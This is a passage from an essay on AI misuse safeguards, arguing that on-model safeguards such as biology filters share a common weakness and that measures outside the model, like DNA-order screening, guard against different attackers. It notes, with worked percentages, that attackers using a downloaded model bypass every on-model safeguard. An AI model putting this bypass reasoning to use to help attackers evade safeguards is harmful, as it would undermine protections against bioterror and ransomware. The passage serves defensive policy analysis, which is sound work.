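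Other mismatches between threat models and real attackers make little difference to the choice of safeguards. A biology filter blocks the same request whatever the user's motive. A developer can close the accounts of a state's hackers without knowing whether they are officers or contractors. Lone ideological attackers are rare, which affects how much to spend on safeguards but not whether a novice can serve as a tripwire.

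### Can one safeguard work against everyone?

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't need an accurate profile of each attacker, because one safeguard can work against several. Anthropic's biology filters, which many people associate with lone terrorists, also limited a scientist working on bird flu to weaker models. Patching a flaw protects a company from gangs, spies and hacktivists.

The reply is less convincing as a reason to keep adding safeguards of the same kind, because such safeguards often share a weakness. Suppose that three safeguards on a model each independently stop 70% of attempts. Together they would let through only 2.7%. But if a fifth of attackers use a downloaded model, which avoids all three, about 22% of attempts would get through. A fourth safeguard on the original model would reduce this only to about 21%, while a measure outside the model that stopped half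 of the remaining attempts would reduce it to 11%.

Different safeguards outside the model could work against different attackers. Someone planning to cause an epidemic with the help of a downloaded model may still need to order DNA, while a ransomware gang using the same model still needs its victims to pay.
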